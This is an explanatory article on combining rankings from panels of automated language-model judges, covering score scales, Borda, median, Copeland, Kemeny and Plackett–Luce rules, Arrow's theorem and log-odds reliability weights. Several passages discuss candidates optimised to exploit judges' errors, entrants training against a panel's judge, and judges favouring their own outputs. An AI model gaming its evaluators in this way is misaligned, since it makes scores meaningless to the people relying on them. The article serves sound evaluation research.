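# Combining rankings from several automated judges, and whether reliability weights survive optimisation

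## What is a panel of automated judges?

An automated judge is a program that rates the output of another program. Developers of language models and translation systems rely on such judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and simpler checks fail too often. For example, a test that looks for an exact match with a stored answer rejects every correct answer that is worded differently. A panel is a set of judges that rate the same material, and an aggregation rule combines their verdicts into one ranking or one winner. The candidates being compared may be several answers to one question or several whole systems.

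Many judges are general-purpose language models prompted to give a rating. Others are reward models, trained on human preferences to return a number for any answer. Translation researchers also use learned metrics, which are models trained to imitate human raters' marks. A panel can mix these types. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entries to a yearly translation contest with two prompted language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi).

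### What a judge takes in and puts out

A judge receives the candidate and usually the task that the candidate answers. Some judges also receive a reference, which is a known good answer. In the WMT25 panel, MetricX and XCOMET compared each translation with a human translation where one existed, while the other three judges worked without a reference. The organisers mixed the two kinds because their weaknesses differ. A poor reference misleads a judge that relies on it, and a judge without a reference may give high marks to fluent text in the wrong language. To prevent the second error, the organisers named the target language in the prompt.

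A judge outputs a score, a preference between two candidates, or a full ranking. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares several formats for the first two: a bare accept or reject, a mark from 1 to 5, a mark from 0 to 100, and a five-step comparison that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Scores can be sorted into a ranking. Pairwise preferences are harder to convert because a judge may put A above B, B above C and C above A, so *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) suggests a voting or tournament scheme to settle the order. They also require more judgements. Four candidates make six pairs, and evaluators often ask about each pair twice with the order swapped, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

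The choice of format affects how much of a judge's knowledge reaches the panel. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for marks from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values, so that two similar answers to the same prompt received the same mark about two times in three. He then took 7,000 pairs of answers and put the direct question, which of the two is better? Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%. Where the marks had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct question drew a verdict almost every time, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. A tied score is therefore weak evidence that the judge cannot tell two candidates apart. (The gain was less dependable when Landesberg moved from pairs to choosing among four answers on a fixed budget of calls.)

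### Why several judges

A single judge's biases affect all its verdicts, so a panel combines several judges in the hope that their biases cancel out. Later work on language-model panels usually starts from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the verdicts of three small models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Over six datasets, the pool matched human judgement better than GPT-4 alone, at less than a seventh of the price. The pool also reduced favouritism. As sole judge, GPT-4 had ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth.

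Panels have since grown, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) studied one with 32 judges. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that they largely make the same ones.

### Scores and ranks

Judges' scores are hard to combine by averaging because the judges use different scales. The table below shows the scores that the five WMT25 judges gave to three of the English–Czech entries. Higher is better in every column.

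| System | CometKiwi | Command A | GPT-4.1 | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 83.7 | 89.4 | −5.5 | 0.639 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.633 | 83.8 | 91.5 | −6.2 | 0.574 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 67.3 | 69.9 | −6.5 | 0.608 |

A plain average of each row puts Gemini-2.5-Pro first, with 34.1 against 33.8 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. But two judges effectively determine that average. Command A's scores for the three systems span 16.5 points and CometKiwi's span 0.025, so CometKiwi has almost no effect on the result. Ranking the systems within each column instead puts Shy-hunyuan-MT first for three of the five judges.

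Judges that use the same scale can still differ in offset, meaning how harsh or lenient they are overall. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human marks (between .47 and .56). *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports a milder case, in which one model on a panel of five gave higher average marks than the other four on every criterion. A reward model's offset has no meaning, because training fixes only the differences between scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore had to set the zero point themselves before they could compare reward models.

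Ranks remove both problems. If a judge's scores all rise by 50 points, or all double, its order of the candidates stays the same. But ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores. In Command A's column, Gemini-2.5-Pro leads Shy-hunyuan-MT by a tenth of a point and Shy-hunyuan-MT leads Laniqo by more than sixteen points, yet each lead counts as one place. This sometimes helps, because even an extreme score can't lift a candidate by more places than the ranking has. When one candidate really is far better than the rest, however, the panel loses the most useful information in its judges' scores.

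Some methods keep the gaps between scores. Kocmi and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores by subtracting the median and dividing by the distance from the 25th percentile to the top, then averaged them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on that method too. Other methods fit each judge's scores to human marks. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic calibration, which finds the best-fitting curve from judge score to human score that never goes down. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats the scores as an ordering and matches their distribution to that of human scores. Both need human marks, which ranks do not. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them up across judges, because a difference of one place may reflect a large difference in quality in one judge's list and almost none in another's.

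### Target quality and reliability

What the judges are meant to measure is the target quality, and it has to be kept apart from the score they give. Afrin and Shihab write the score of judge $j$ for candidate $a$ under prompt $x$, after conversion to a common scale, as

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a).$$

Here $q$ is the target quality, $b_j$ is the judge's offset for that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies from candidate to candidate. The offset raises or lowers all candidates for a prompt equally without changing their order, so ranking removes it. Ranking does not remove $e_j$, which can change the order. A bias toward long answers, or toward text from the judge's own model family, is an error of this type.

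Nobody observes $q$ directly. Evaluators estimate a judge's reliability on a calibration set, a collection of held-out candidates with labels they trust, from human raters or from an exact checker. Several measures are in use:

- Accuracy is the share of items, or of pairs, on which the judge's verdict matches the label.
- Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck: it is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.
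- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the judge scores a random good candidate above a random bad one (0.5 is guessing).
- Rank correlation compares two orders; Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order when there are no ties.

AUC and rank correlation, like ranks themselves, are unaffected by the scale and offset of a judge's scores. Accuracy against a fixed pass mark depends on both, so a judge that ranks candidates perfectly can still fail half the good ones if its scores are low enough. WMT (2026) evaluates learned translation metrics by their correlation with human scores, both for single segments and for the whole corpus.

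A judge can correlate reasonably well with reference labels overall and still be poor at picking the best answer to a prompt. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. But when he used it to pick the best of the four answers, it delivered only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect picker would have made. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. The judge's scores matched the labels on which prompts generally drew good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Reliability for a panel that selects answers should therefore be measured by comparing answers to the same prompt.

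Even then, the figure was measured on the candidates in the calibration set. It applies to new candidates if they resemble the old ones, but they may not once someone uses the panel's score to produce them.

### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects outputs or trains a model to score well with the judges. Its mildest common form is best-of-K selection, where someone draws K answers from a model and keeps only the one the panel scores highest. The model does not change, so the chosen answer is always one it could have written without the selection.

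Tuning a prompt against the panel's score has a broader effect. A person or program rewrites the model's instructions, checks the panel's score on a sample of tasks, keeps the best-scoring wording and repeats the process from there. Any fit to the judges' preferences can build up over rounds and affects every later answer.

Reinforcement learning on the score has the deepest effect because it adjusts the model's parameters. After each batch of answers, the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. Training can therefore lead to kinds of text that the original model would almost never have produced.

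Researchers often measure optimisation pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats it as a limit on how far the optimiser may move. For best-of-K selection, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which gives 0.6 for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, so each further increase takes many more samples. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They caution against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-K for a similar effect. The ordering from selection to training is a rule of thumb about how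 far each method can go, and choosing among sixty thousand samples may well apply more pressure than a few steps of training.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The WMT25 panel was already a target when it ranked the entrants. Kocmi and colleagues note that some entrants had used the panel's prompt-based judge as a reward model, and that others may have gained from re-ranking their translations with automatic metrics. They published the panel's ranking as preliminary and left the official ranking to human raters, except for systems that the human evaluation had no room for. The next year, the WMT organisers (2026) planned human evaluation for all systems, except perhaps obviously bad outliers.

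### How a panel differs from an electorate

Much of the theory of combining rankings comes from the study of elections, where the candidates are fixed during voting and the classic worry is that a voter who knows the rule will misreport, ranking a strong rival last to help a favourite. Automated judges have no stake in the outcome and rank the same way under any rule, but the candidates change as selection, prompt tuning or training fits them to the judges' errors. A judge is fooled when it ranks a bad candidate high because the candidate exploits its errors. A rule that gives voters no reason to misreport doesn't prevent this, because a fooled judge still reports the ranking it actually produced.

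Whoever builds a panel must choose a rule for combining the judges' results and decide how much weight each judge gets. Kocmi and colleagues averaged rescaled scores. For the related problem of ranking systems across many benchmark tasks, *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the order that disagrees least with the individual rankings. The WMT25 panel weighted all its judges equally, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) cautions that doing so can make the combined verdict worse when the judges aren't equally reliable. It remains to be settled which rule and weights to use when the candidates are adapting to the panel.

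## How do rules turn several rankings into one?

Borda count, median rank and worst rank are aggregation rules that reduce each candidate's ranks to one number and sort the candidates by it. Copeland and Kemeny instead start by counting, for each pair of candidates, how many judges rank one above the other.

The choice of rule often makes no difference. For the three English–Czech translation systems in the table above, all five rules put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. The rules can disagree when a minority of judges puts the majority's favourite far down the list. Suppose that five judges rank four answers:

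- Three judges rank them A, B, C, D.
- Two judges rank them B, C, D, A.

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of candidates (here 4), $m$ is the number of judges (here 5), and $r_j(a)$ is the rank that judge $j$ gives candidate $a$, where 1 is best.

### Borda count, median rank and worst rank

Under the Borda count, each judge gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it:

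$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(n - r_j(a)\big).$$

A gets three points from each of three judges and none from the other two, for a total of 9. B gets two points from each of those three judges and three from each of the other two, for a total of 12. C gets 7 and D gets 2, so the panel's ranking is B, A, C, D. Sorting by mean rank (1.6 for B, 2.2 for A, 2.6 for C and 3.6 for D) gives the same order, because the points from each judge are 4 minus the rank.

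The median rule orders candidates by their median rank, the middle value when a candidate's ranks are listed in order. A's ranks are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, so its median is 1. B's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, so its median is 2. C's median is 3 and D's is 4, so the ranking is A, B, C, D. With an even number of judges, the median is usually the average of the two middle values.

Medians of ranks take few distinct values, so ties are common. If three judges give the rankings ABCD, BADC and CABD, both A and B have a median rank of 2. Whoever runs the panel can break the tie with a second criterion, such as the mean rank, which favours A here, or leave it in place. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, call a ranking with ties a bucket ranking and argue that it is often the better summary, since a strict order forces a choice between candidates that the data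 barely separate.

The worst-rank rule orders candidates by the lowest place any judge gives them, $\max_j r_j(a)$. B wins because no judge places it below second, and C comes next with a worst rank of 3. Because one judge's low ranking can decide a candidate's position, A and D tie for last with a worst rank of 4, even though three of the five judges put A first and D last.

### Copeland and Kemeny

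Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of judges who rank $a$ above $b$. In the example, A beats each of B, C and D by three judges to two. All five judges rank B above C and C above D.

Copeland's method scores each candidate by the number of opponents it beats by a majority, minus the number that beat it, whatever the margins. A wins all three of its contests, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

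Kemeny's method scores whole rankings. For each possible order $\sigma$, one adds up the judges who disagree with it on each pair:

$$K(\sigma) = \sum_{a \text{ above } b \text{ in } \sigma} N(b,a).$$

The order with the smallest total wins. Here the judges agree on B, C and D, so the only open question is where A goes:

| Order | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 |
| B, A, C, D | 7 |
| B, C, A, D | 8 |
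| B, C, D, A | 9 |

Putting A first contradicts two judges on three pairs, and each place A moves down adds one more contradiction. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, D. The next table shows the scores from the rules that score candidates individually.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A |
| Worst rank | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
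| Copeland wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

### Why the winners differ

The Borda count depends on how far A falls in the two dissenting rankings. If those two judges had put A second, behind B, A would have beaten B by 13 points to 12. In third place, A has 11 points and loses. Median rank, Copeland and Kemeny all put A first in both cases, because three of the five judges prefer A to everything else.

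Whether a rule should count how low some judges rank A depends on why they rank it low. B is the better choice if two judges rank A last because they detected a serious mistake that the other three missed, but the majority is right if the two share a bias against A's style. The same question arises when most of the judges have been fooled.

Under a simple model of judges' errors, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. Suppose that a true order exists and that each judge gets each pair right with the same probability $p$, above one half, with independent errors. (Strictly, one also has to condition on each judge's verdicts forming a ranking.) The log-probability of the judges' rankings, given a true order $\sigma$, is then a constant minus $K(\sigma)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is highest for the Kemeny ranking because that ranking minimises $K(\sigma)$. Peyton Young traced this result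 back to Condorcet's work in the eighteenth century.

But the candidate at the top of the most likely order is not always the one most likely to be best. A candidate's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that it heads. If every order is equally likely beforehand and judges are right on 60% of pairs, B is the best answer with probability 0.51 and A with probability 0.42, although A, B, C, D is still the most likely single order. If judges are right on two thirds of pairs, A leads by 0.53 to 0.45. So Borda's winner is more likely to be best when judges are poor, and Kemeny's is when they are somewhat better. The calculation assumes that judges make independent errors, and Kohli's finding that nine judges carried about two effective votes suggests that errors in real panels are far from independent.

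### Rules as distances

An aggregation rule can also choose the ranking closest to the judges' rankings. Goibert and colleagues define a consensus ranking as the one with the smallest average distance to the rankings in the data, so each measure of distance gives its own rule.

Kemeny uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Borda uses squared differences in rank, the quantity behind Spearman's rank correlation:

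$$\sum_{j}\sum_{a} \big(\sigma(a) - r_j(a)\big)^2.$$

If we expand the square, only the products $\sigma(a)\,r_j(a)$ depend on the order chosen. Sorting by mean rank maximises their sum and so minimises the total squared difference, which in the example is 18 for B, A, C, D and 24 for A, B, C, D. Squaring also explains why Borda is sensitive to A's fall. If the panel puts A first, each judge who has it fourth adds $3^2 = 9$ for A, compared with 3 on Kendall's count.

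The median can be read in a similar way, because it is the number with the smallest total absolute distance to a set of numbers. When the medians are 1, 2, 3 and 4, as they are here, the order they give has the smallest total of absolute rank differences from the judges' rankings (12, against 14 for Borda's order). The worst-rank rule favours the candidate whose largest distance from first place is smallest. With an odd number of judges, Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many majority verdicts would have to change for them to beat every rival. A needs no changes, B one, C two and D three.

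### What the rules cost

Borda, median rank and worst rank require little more than sorting. Copeland requires a count for every pair, or about 5,000 counts for a hundred candidates. Kemeny is much harder because it compares whole orders. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, ten have 3.6 million and twenty have more than $10^{18}$. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of candidates.

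Finding the Kemeny ranking is manageable when there are few candidates. A program can build the best order up from smaller groups, which takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ candidates instead of $n!$, so twenty candidates involve about a million groups. The computation becomes a practical problem when a panel ranks hundreds of samples at once. The Borda ranking takes less computation and can be used instead. Goibert and colleagues cite a proof that it never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. That is the worst case, and in the example Borda's order has seven disagreements against a minimum of six.

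Judging the candidates often takes longer than combining the rankings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce judging time by asking each of six models to rank only three of the six candidates. They chose the subsets so that the comparisons connected every candidate to every other. On all four sets of questions, the combined Kemeny rankings agreed with a human-voted leaderboard about as well as those built from full rankings. Kemeny suits such partial data because it needs only counts of how often one candidate was ranked above another, whereas a median of ranks means little if the judges ranked different subsets.

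### What the rules guarantee

Theorists compare rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are properties that hold for every possible set of rankings. All five rules treat all judges alike and all candidates alike. They also satisfy unanimity, which means that if every judge ranks one candidate above another, the combined ranking does too. The rules differ in how closely they follow majorities.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats each rival by a majority. Copeland and Kemeny always put such a candidate first. Borda and worst rank may not, as A's defeat shows. Median rank lies in between. It always puts first a candidate that more than half of the judges rank first, but it can miss a Condorcet winner that has no such majority. Take five judges with these rankings:

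- Two judges rank P, Q, R, S.
- One judge ranks Q, R, P, S.
- One judge ranks Q, S, P, R.
- One judge ranks R, S, P, Q.

P beats each of the others by three to two, but ranking by the median puts Q first. P's ranks are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, with a median of 3, and Q's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, with a median of 2.

| Rule | What it minimises | Computation | First choice of a majority always wins | Condorcet winner always wins |
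|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | squared rank differences | sorting | no | no |
| Median rank | absolute rank differences, candidate by candidate | sorting | yes | no |
| Worst rank | largest distance from first place | sorting | no | no |
| Copeland | majority verdicts against a candidate | counting pairs | yes | yes |
| Kemeny | pairwise disagreements | NP-hard | yes | yes |

If two separate panels produce the same ranking under Borda, the combined panel produces it too, because the points add up. Kemeny also has this property, and Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only rule that has it while also treating candidates equally and satisfying a version of Condorcet's condition. Copeland lacks the property, so if a panel is split by subject or language, both halves can agree on a ranking that the whole panel does not produce.

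### Arrow's theorem

No rule has every property one might want. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule based on rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- It returns a ranking, possibly with ties, for every combination of judges' rankings.
- If every judge ranks X above Y, the panel ranks X above Y.
- The panel's order of X and Y depends only on how each judge orders X and Y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
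- No single judge is a dictator whose preferences always decide the panel's.

The five rules meet every condition except independence, so under each of them the panel's order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the batch. If C and D are removed from the example, Borda ranks A above B.

A majority vote on each pair satisfies independence, but it may not produce a ranking. Suppose three judges rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Copeland gives each candidate one win and one defeat, and Borda, median rank and worst rank also tie all three. Under Kemeny, three orders tie with four disagreements each.

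Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report their rankings honestly, so it applies in full to automated judges. Misreporting is the subject of a separate theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which matters less here. Arrow's theorem does not apply to scores. Comparing X and Y by their total scores involves no other candidate, so independence holds, but the judges' scales have to be comparable. The WMT25 scores showed how far apart such scales can be.

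### Cycles within one judge

So far each judge has supplied a ranking. Many judges supply pairwise verdicts instead, and a single judge's verdicts may already form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, revive an old measure of this problem, the coefficient of consistency, which statisticians devised for human judges. It counts circular triads, meaning cycles of three candidates. If $s_i$ is the number of candidates that candidate $i$ beats, the number of circular triads is

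$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every triad without a cycle contains exactly one candidate that beats the other two, and the sum counts those triads. The coefficient is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest number of circular triads possible for $n$ candidates. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three to D, has one circular triad out of a possible two, so $\zeta$ is 0.5. If a judge chooses at random for each pair, a quarter of all triads are circular on average, so $\zeta$ is close to 0 for long lists.

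Earlier studies reviewed by Pokharel and colleagues found that such cycles are common in language models' verdicts and that weaker judges produce more of them. One study found more cycles among candidates of similar quality. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny can use cyclic verdicts because they need only wins and losses, although Borda then counts wins instead of places. Median rank and worst rank need a ranking from each judge, so someone has to break the cycles first, and the result depends partly on how they do it.

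A judge without cycles may still be unreliable, because it could follow one order consistently within each run but pick a new random order every time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared rankings across repeated runs, using Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models to set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients. The Llama model's verdicts had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least from run to run.

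### Fitted models

A different approach treats the rankings as noisy data about hidden strengths. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best candidate from all of them, then the best of the rest, and so on:

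$$P(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{\gamma_{a_k}}{\gamma_{a_k} + \gamma_{a_{k+1}} + \dots + \gamma_{a_n}}.$$

A program finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable and sorts the candidates by them. The strengths are unique, up to a common factor, if a chain of wins leads from every candidate to every other. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, chose Plackett–Luce for these reasons and because it works with missing data.

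When every judge ranks every candidate, Bradley–Terry orders the candidates by total pairwise wins, which is the Borda order, although its fitted strengths also show how large the gaps are. Plackett–Luce can produce a different order, as it does in the five-judge example. Its fitted strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.58 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.16 for A and 0.06 for D. A comes third although three of the five judges rank it first. The model treats each of the two dissenting rankings as three successive rejections of A, the last in favour of D, which is otherwise the weakest candidate.

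Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that Plackett–Luce can contradict consistent pairwise majorities. They also list independence of irrelevant alternatives among its strengths, but they mean Duncan Luce's property, which says that within the model the odds between two candidates do not depend on which others are present. Arrow's condition concerns the ranking produced from the data. Adding or removing a candidate changes the data and may change the fitted strengths of the rest, so Arrow's theorem still applies when the ranking comes from a fitted model.

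### Evidence on fixed outputs

Experiments that compare unweighted rules on fixed outputs disagree about which is best. In the most detailed one, Gao and colleagues had six models (three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models) answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymised answers, including their own. For each question, they combined the six rankings under several rules and measured each result's correlation with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The table gives the average correlation on five of the ten question sets. The single judge in each row is the one that did best on that set, which nobody could have known in advance.

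| Question set | Best single judge | Borda | Copeland | Dodgson | "Kendall" | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.695 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.596 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | 0.376 | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.335 | 0.365 |
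| Creative writing | 0.465 | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.486 |

Kemeny beat Borda in every comparison in the study, by 0.02 to 0.08. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be chance, even though results on single questions varied widely. Dodgson's rule, which counts how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would make a candidate the Condorcet winner, beat Kemeny on the programming questions and on some of the questions GPT-4 had written for the study. On the Chinese exams the best single judge beat every rule, and Borda did worse than the best single judge on several sets. One likely reason is that weak judges get an equal vote, which is the usual argument for reliability weights.

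The "Kendall" column gives a reason for caution about the size of Kemeny's lead. Gao and colleagues describe that rule as identical to Kemeny when all rankings are complete, as theirs were meant to be. Yet Kemeny scored higher every time, by 0.01 to 0.04. With six judges, many pairs split three to three and several orders tie for the fewest disagreements, so the two programs may have broken ties differently. If the "Kendall" scores are used in place of Kemeny's, the lead over Borda shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.04. The paper shows other signs of careless handling. It reports results for one question set twice, with Borda at 0.302 in one place and 0.414 in the other. In an example with the rankings A, B, C, then B, A, C, then C, A, B, it gives B, A, C as the Kemeny answer, but that order has four disagreements and A, B, C has three.

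The study is also limited because it treated Chatbot Arena's single ranking of the six models for each subject as the correct ranking for every question in that subject. If a usually weaker model wrote the better answer to a particular question, a panel that recognised this scored lower. The correlations therefore measure agreement with the models' general reputation among voters, which is only loosely related to the intended target, the quality of each answer.

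Gao and colleagues also checked whether Kemeny dampens the models' preference for their own answers. On three sets of questions, leaving out each model's ranking of itself moved no model by more than about a third of a place. They ran this check only with Kemeny, so it does not show that another rule would have done worse.

An older comparison by Ghosh and colleagues favours fitted models. They treated each test item as a voter that ranks language models by how well they did on it. They then combined these rankings and used Kendall's tau to compare the result with the models' average scores on the same benchmarks. On two collections of language tests, Plackett–Luce was slightly ahead of Borda (0.88 against 0.81, and 0.99 against 0.95). The gap was much larger on two collections that mix text and images (0.79 against 0.35, and 0.64 against 0.08).

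The large gaps come from data unlike a panel's. In the mixed collections, many models lacked results for many of the tests, and the tests used different kinds of scores. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gaps to Borda's equal spacing of ranks, which they think amplifies noise, but missing entries may matter more. First place among three models earns two Borda points, while tenth place among twenty earns ten, so a model can gain points just by appearing in long lists. A panel in which every judge ranks every candidate doesn't have this problem. Ghosh and colleagues also used an average of scores as their yardstick, which differs from human preference, and they did not test Kemeny.

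The choice between median and mean also arises when judges give scores. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models acting as lawyers in interviews with simulated clients, and took the median of the marks from three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). If two judges give 0.6 and the third gives 0, the median is 0.6 and the mean is 0.4. The median would still be 0.6 however far the third mark fell below the other two. For a criterion that is either met or missed, the median of three marks is the majority's verdict.

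A judge in this panel does not mark models from its own company, and Zhang and colleagues average the two remaining marks in those cases. This is still the median, because the median of two numbers is by convention their average. But those models lose the protection against an outlier, and different sets of judges mark different entries in the same league table. If the absent judge is harsher or more lenient than the other two, its company's models gain or lose by its absence. Rankings would avoid that only if each judge compared the same candidates.

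The results of these studies can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues left out Plackett–Luce, Ghosh and colleagues left out Kemeny, and *DLawBench* combines scores where the other two combine ranks. Each result also depends on what counted as correct. Kemeny's small lead holds for complete rankings from six judges, measured against a leaderboard based on human votes, while Plackett–Luce's large lead holds for incomplete test results, measured against average scores. In all of the studies, the candidates were written before any judge saw them, and nobody revised an answer to score better with the panel.

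## How are judges weighted by reliability?

If a calibration set shows how often each judge is right, whoever runs the panel can give more weight to the more accurate judges. For a choice between two answers, an exact formula gives each judge's weight, but it requires that the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known.

### The best weights for a two-way choice

Suppose that one of two answers, A and B, is better, that each is equally likely to be the better one, and that judge $i$ picks the better one with probability $p_i$. A vote for A from this judge is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better. That ratio is the judge's odds of being right: 9 for a judge with an accuracy of 90%, and 1 for a coin toss. When errors are independent the odds multiply, so the panel should choose A if

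$$\prod_{i \text{ votes A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;>\; \prod_{i \text{ votes B}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which judge $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The result comes from *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982). A judge with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and a judge below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

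Take three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges have only 1.69 between them, so they can never outvote the strongest, and the panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right when at least two judges are:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.868.$$

The two weaker judges add nothing to this panel, and giving them equal votes lowers its performance by three percentage points. But small changes to the panel make them useful, as the table shows.

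| Accuracies | What the best weights amount to | Weighted vote | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | the 0.9 judge decides alone | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | simple majority | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | the 0.9 judge decides unless all the others disagree | 91.7% | 89.0% |

In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush call the case where one judge decides the "expert rule", and set out when that rule, simple majority or a rule between the two is best.

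The formula for the weights matters as much as the decision to use them. If each judge's weight is simply its accuracy, the two weaker judges in the first panel outvote the strongest by 1.4 to 0.9, just as they would under simple majority. If the weight is accuracy minus one half, the strongest judge has 0.4 votes and the weaker two have 0.2 each, so the vote is tied.

### What the formula assumes

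*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, a later paper on the same problem, lists the conditions: the voters have known abilities, want the same thing, vote independently and face two symmetric alternatives. Symmetry is the easiest to relax. If answer A comes from a model that writes the better answer 80% of the time, one adds $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to A's side before counting the votes. A judge that favours whichever answer it reads first needs two weights, one for each verdict, because its vote for the first answer is weaker evidence than its vote for the second.

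Independence is harder to do without. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call it the only truly restrictive assumption of the basic model. They show that when it holds, the panel's chance of error is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi = \sum_i (p_i - \tfrac12)\,w_i$. For the panel of three above, this bound is 54%, which is too loose to be useful, but for 32 independent judges with an accuracy of 70% it guarantees an error rate below 7%. When independence fails, the weights can greatly reduce the panel's accuracy. Suppose that the four weaker judges in the last row of the table are copies of one model and always vote alike. Their combined weight is 3.39, while the 0.9 judge has a weight of 2.20, so they overrule that judge whenever they disagree with it, and the panel's accuracy drops from 91.7% to 70%.

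The formula also requires each judge's accuracy on the answers the panel will judge. Accuracy measured on a calibration set may differ from this once someone optimises the answers against the panel.

### When the calibration set is small

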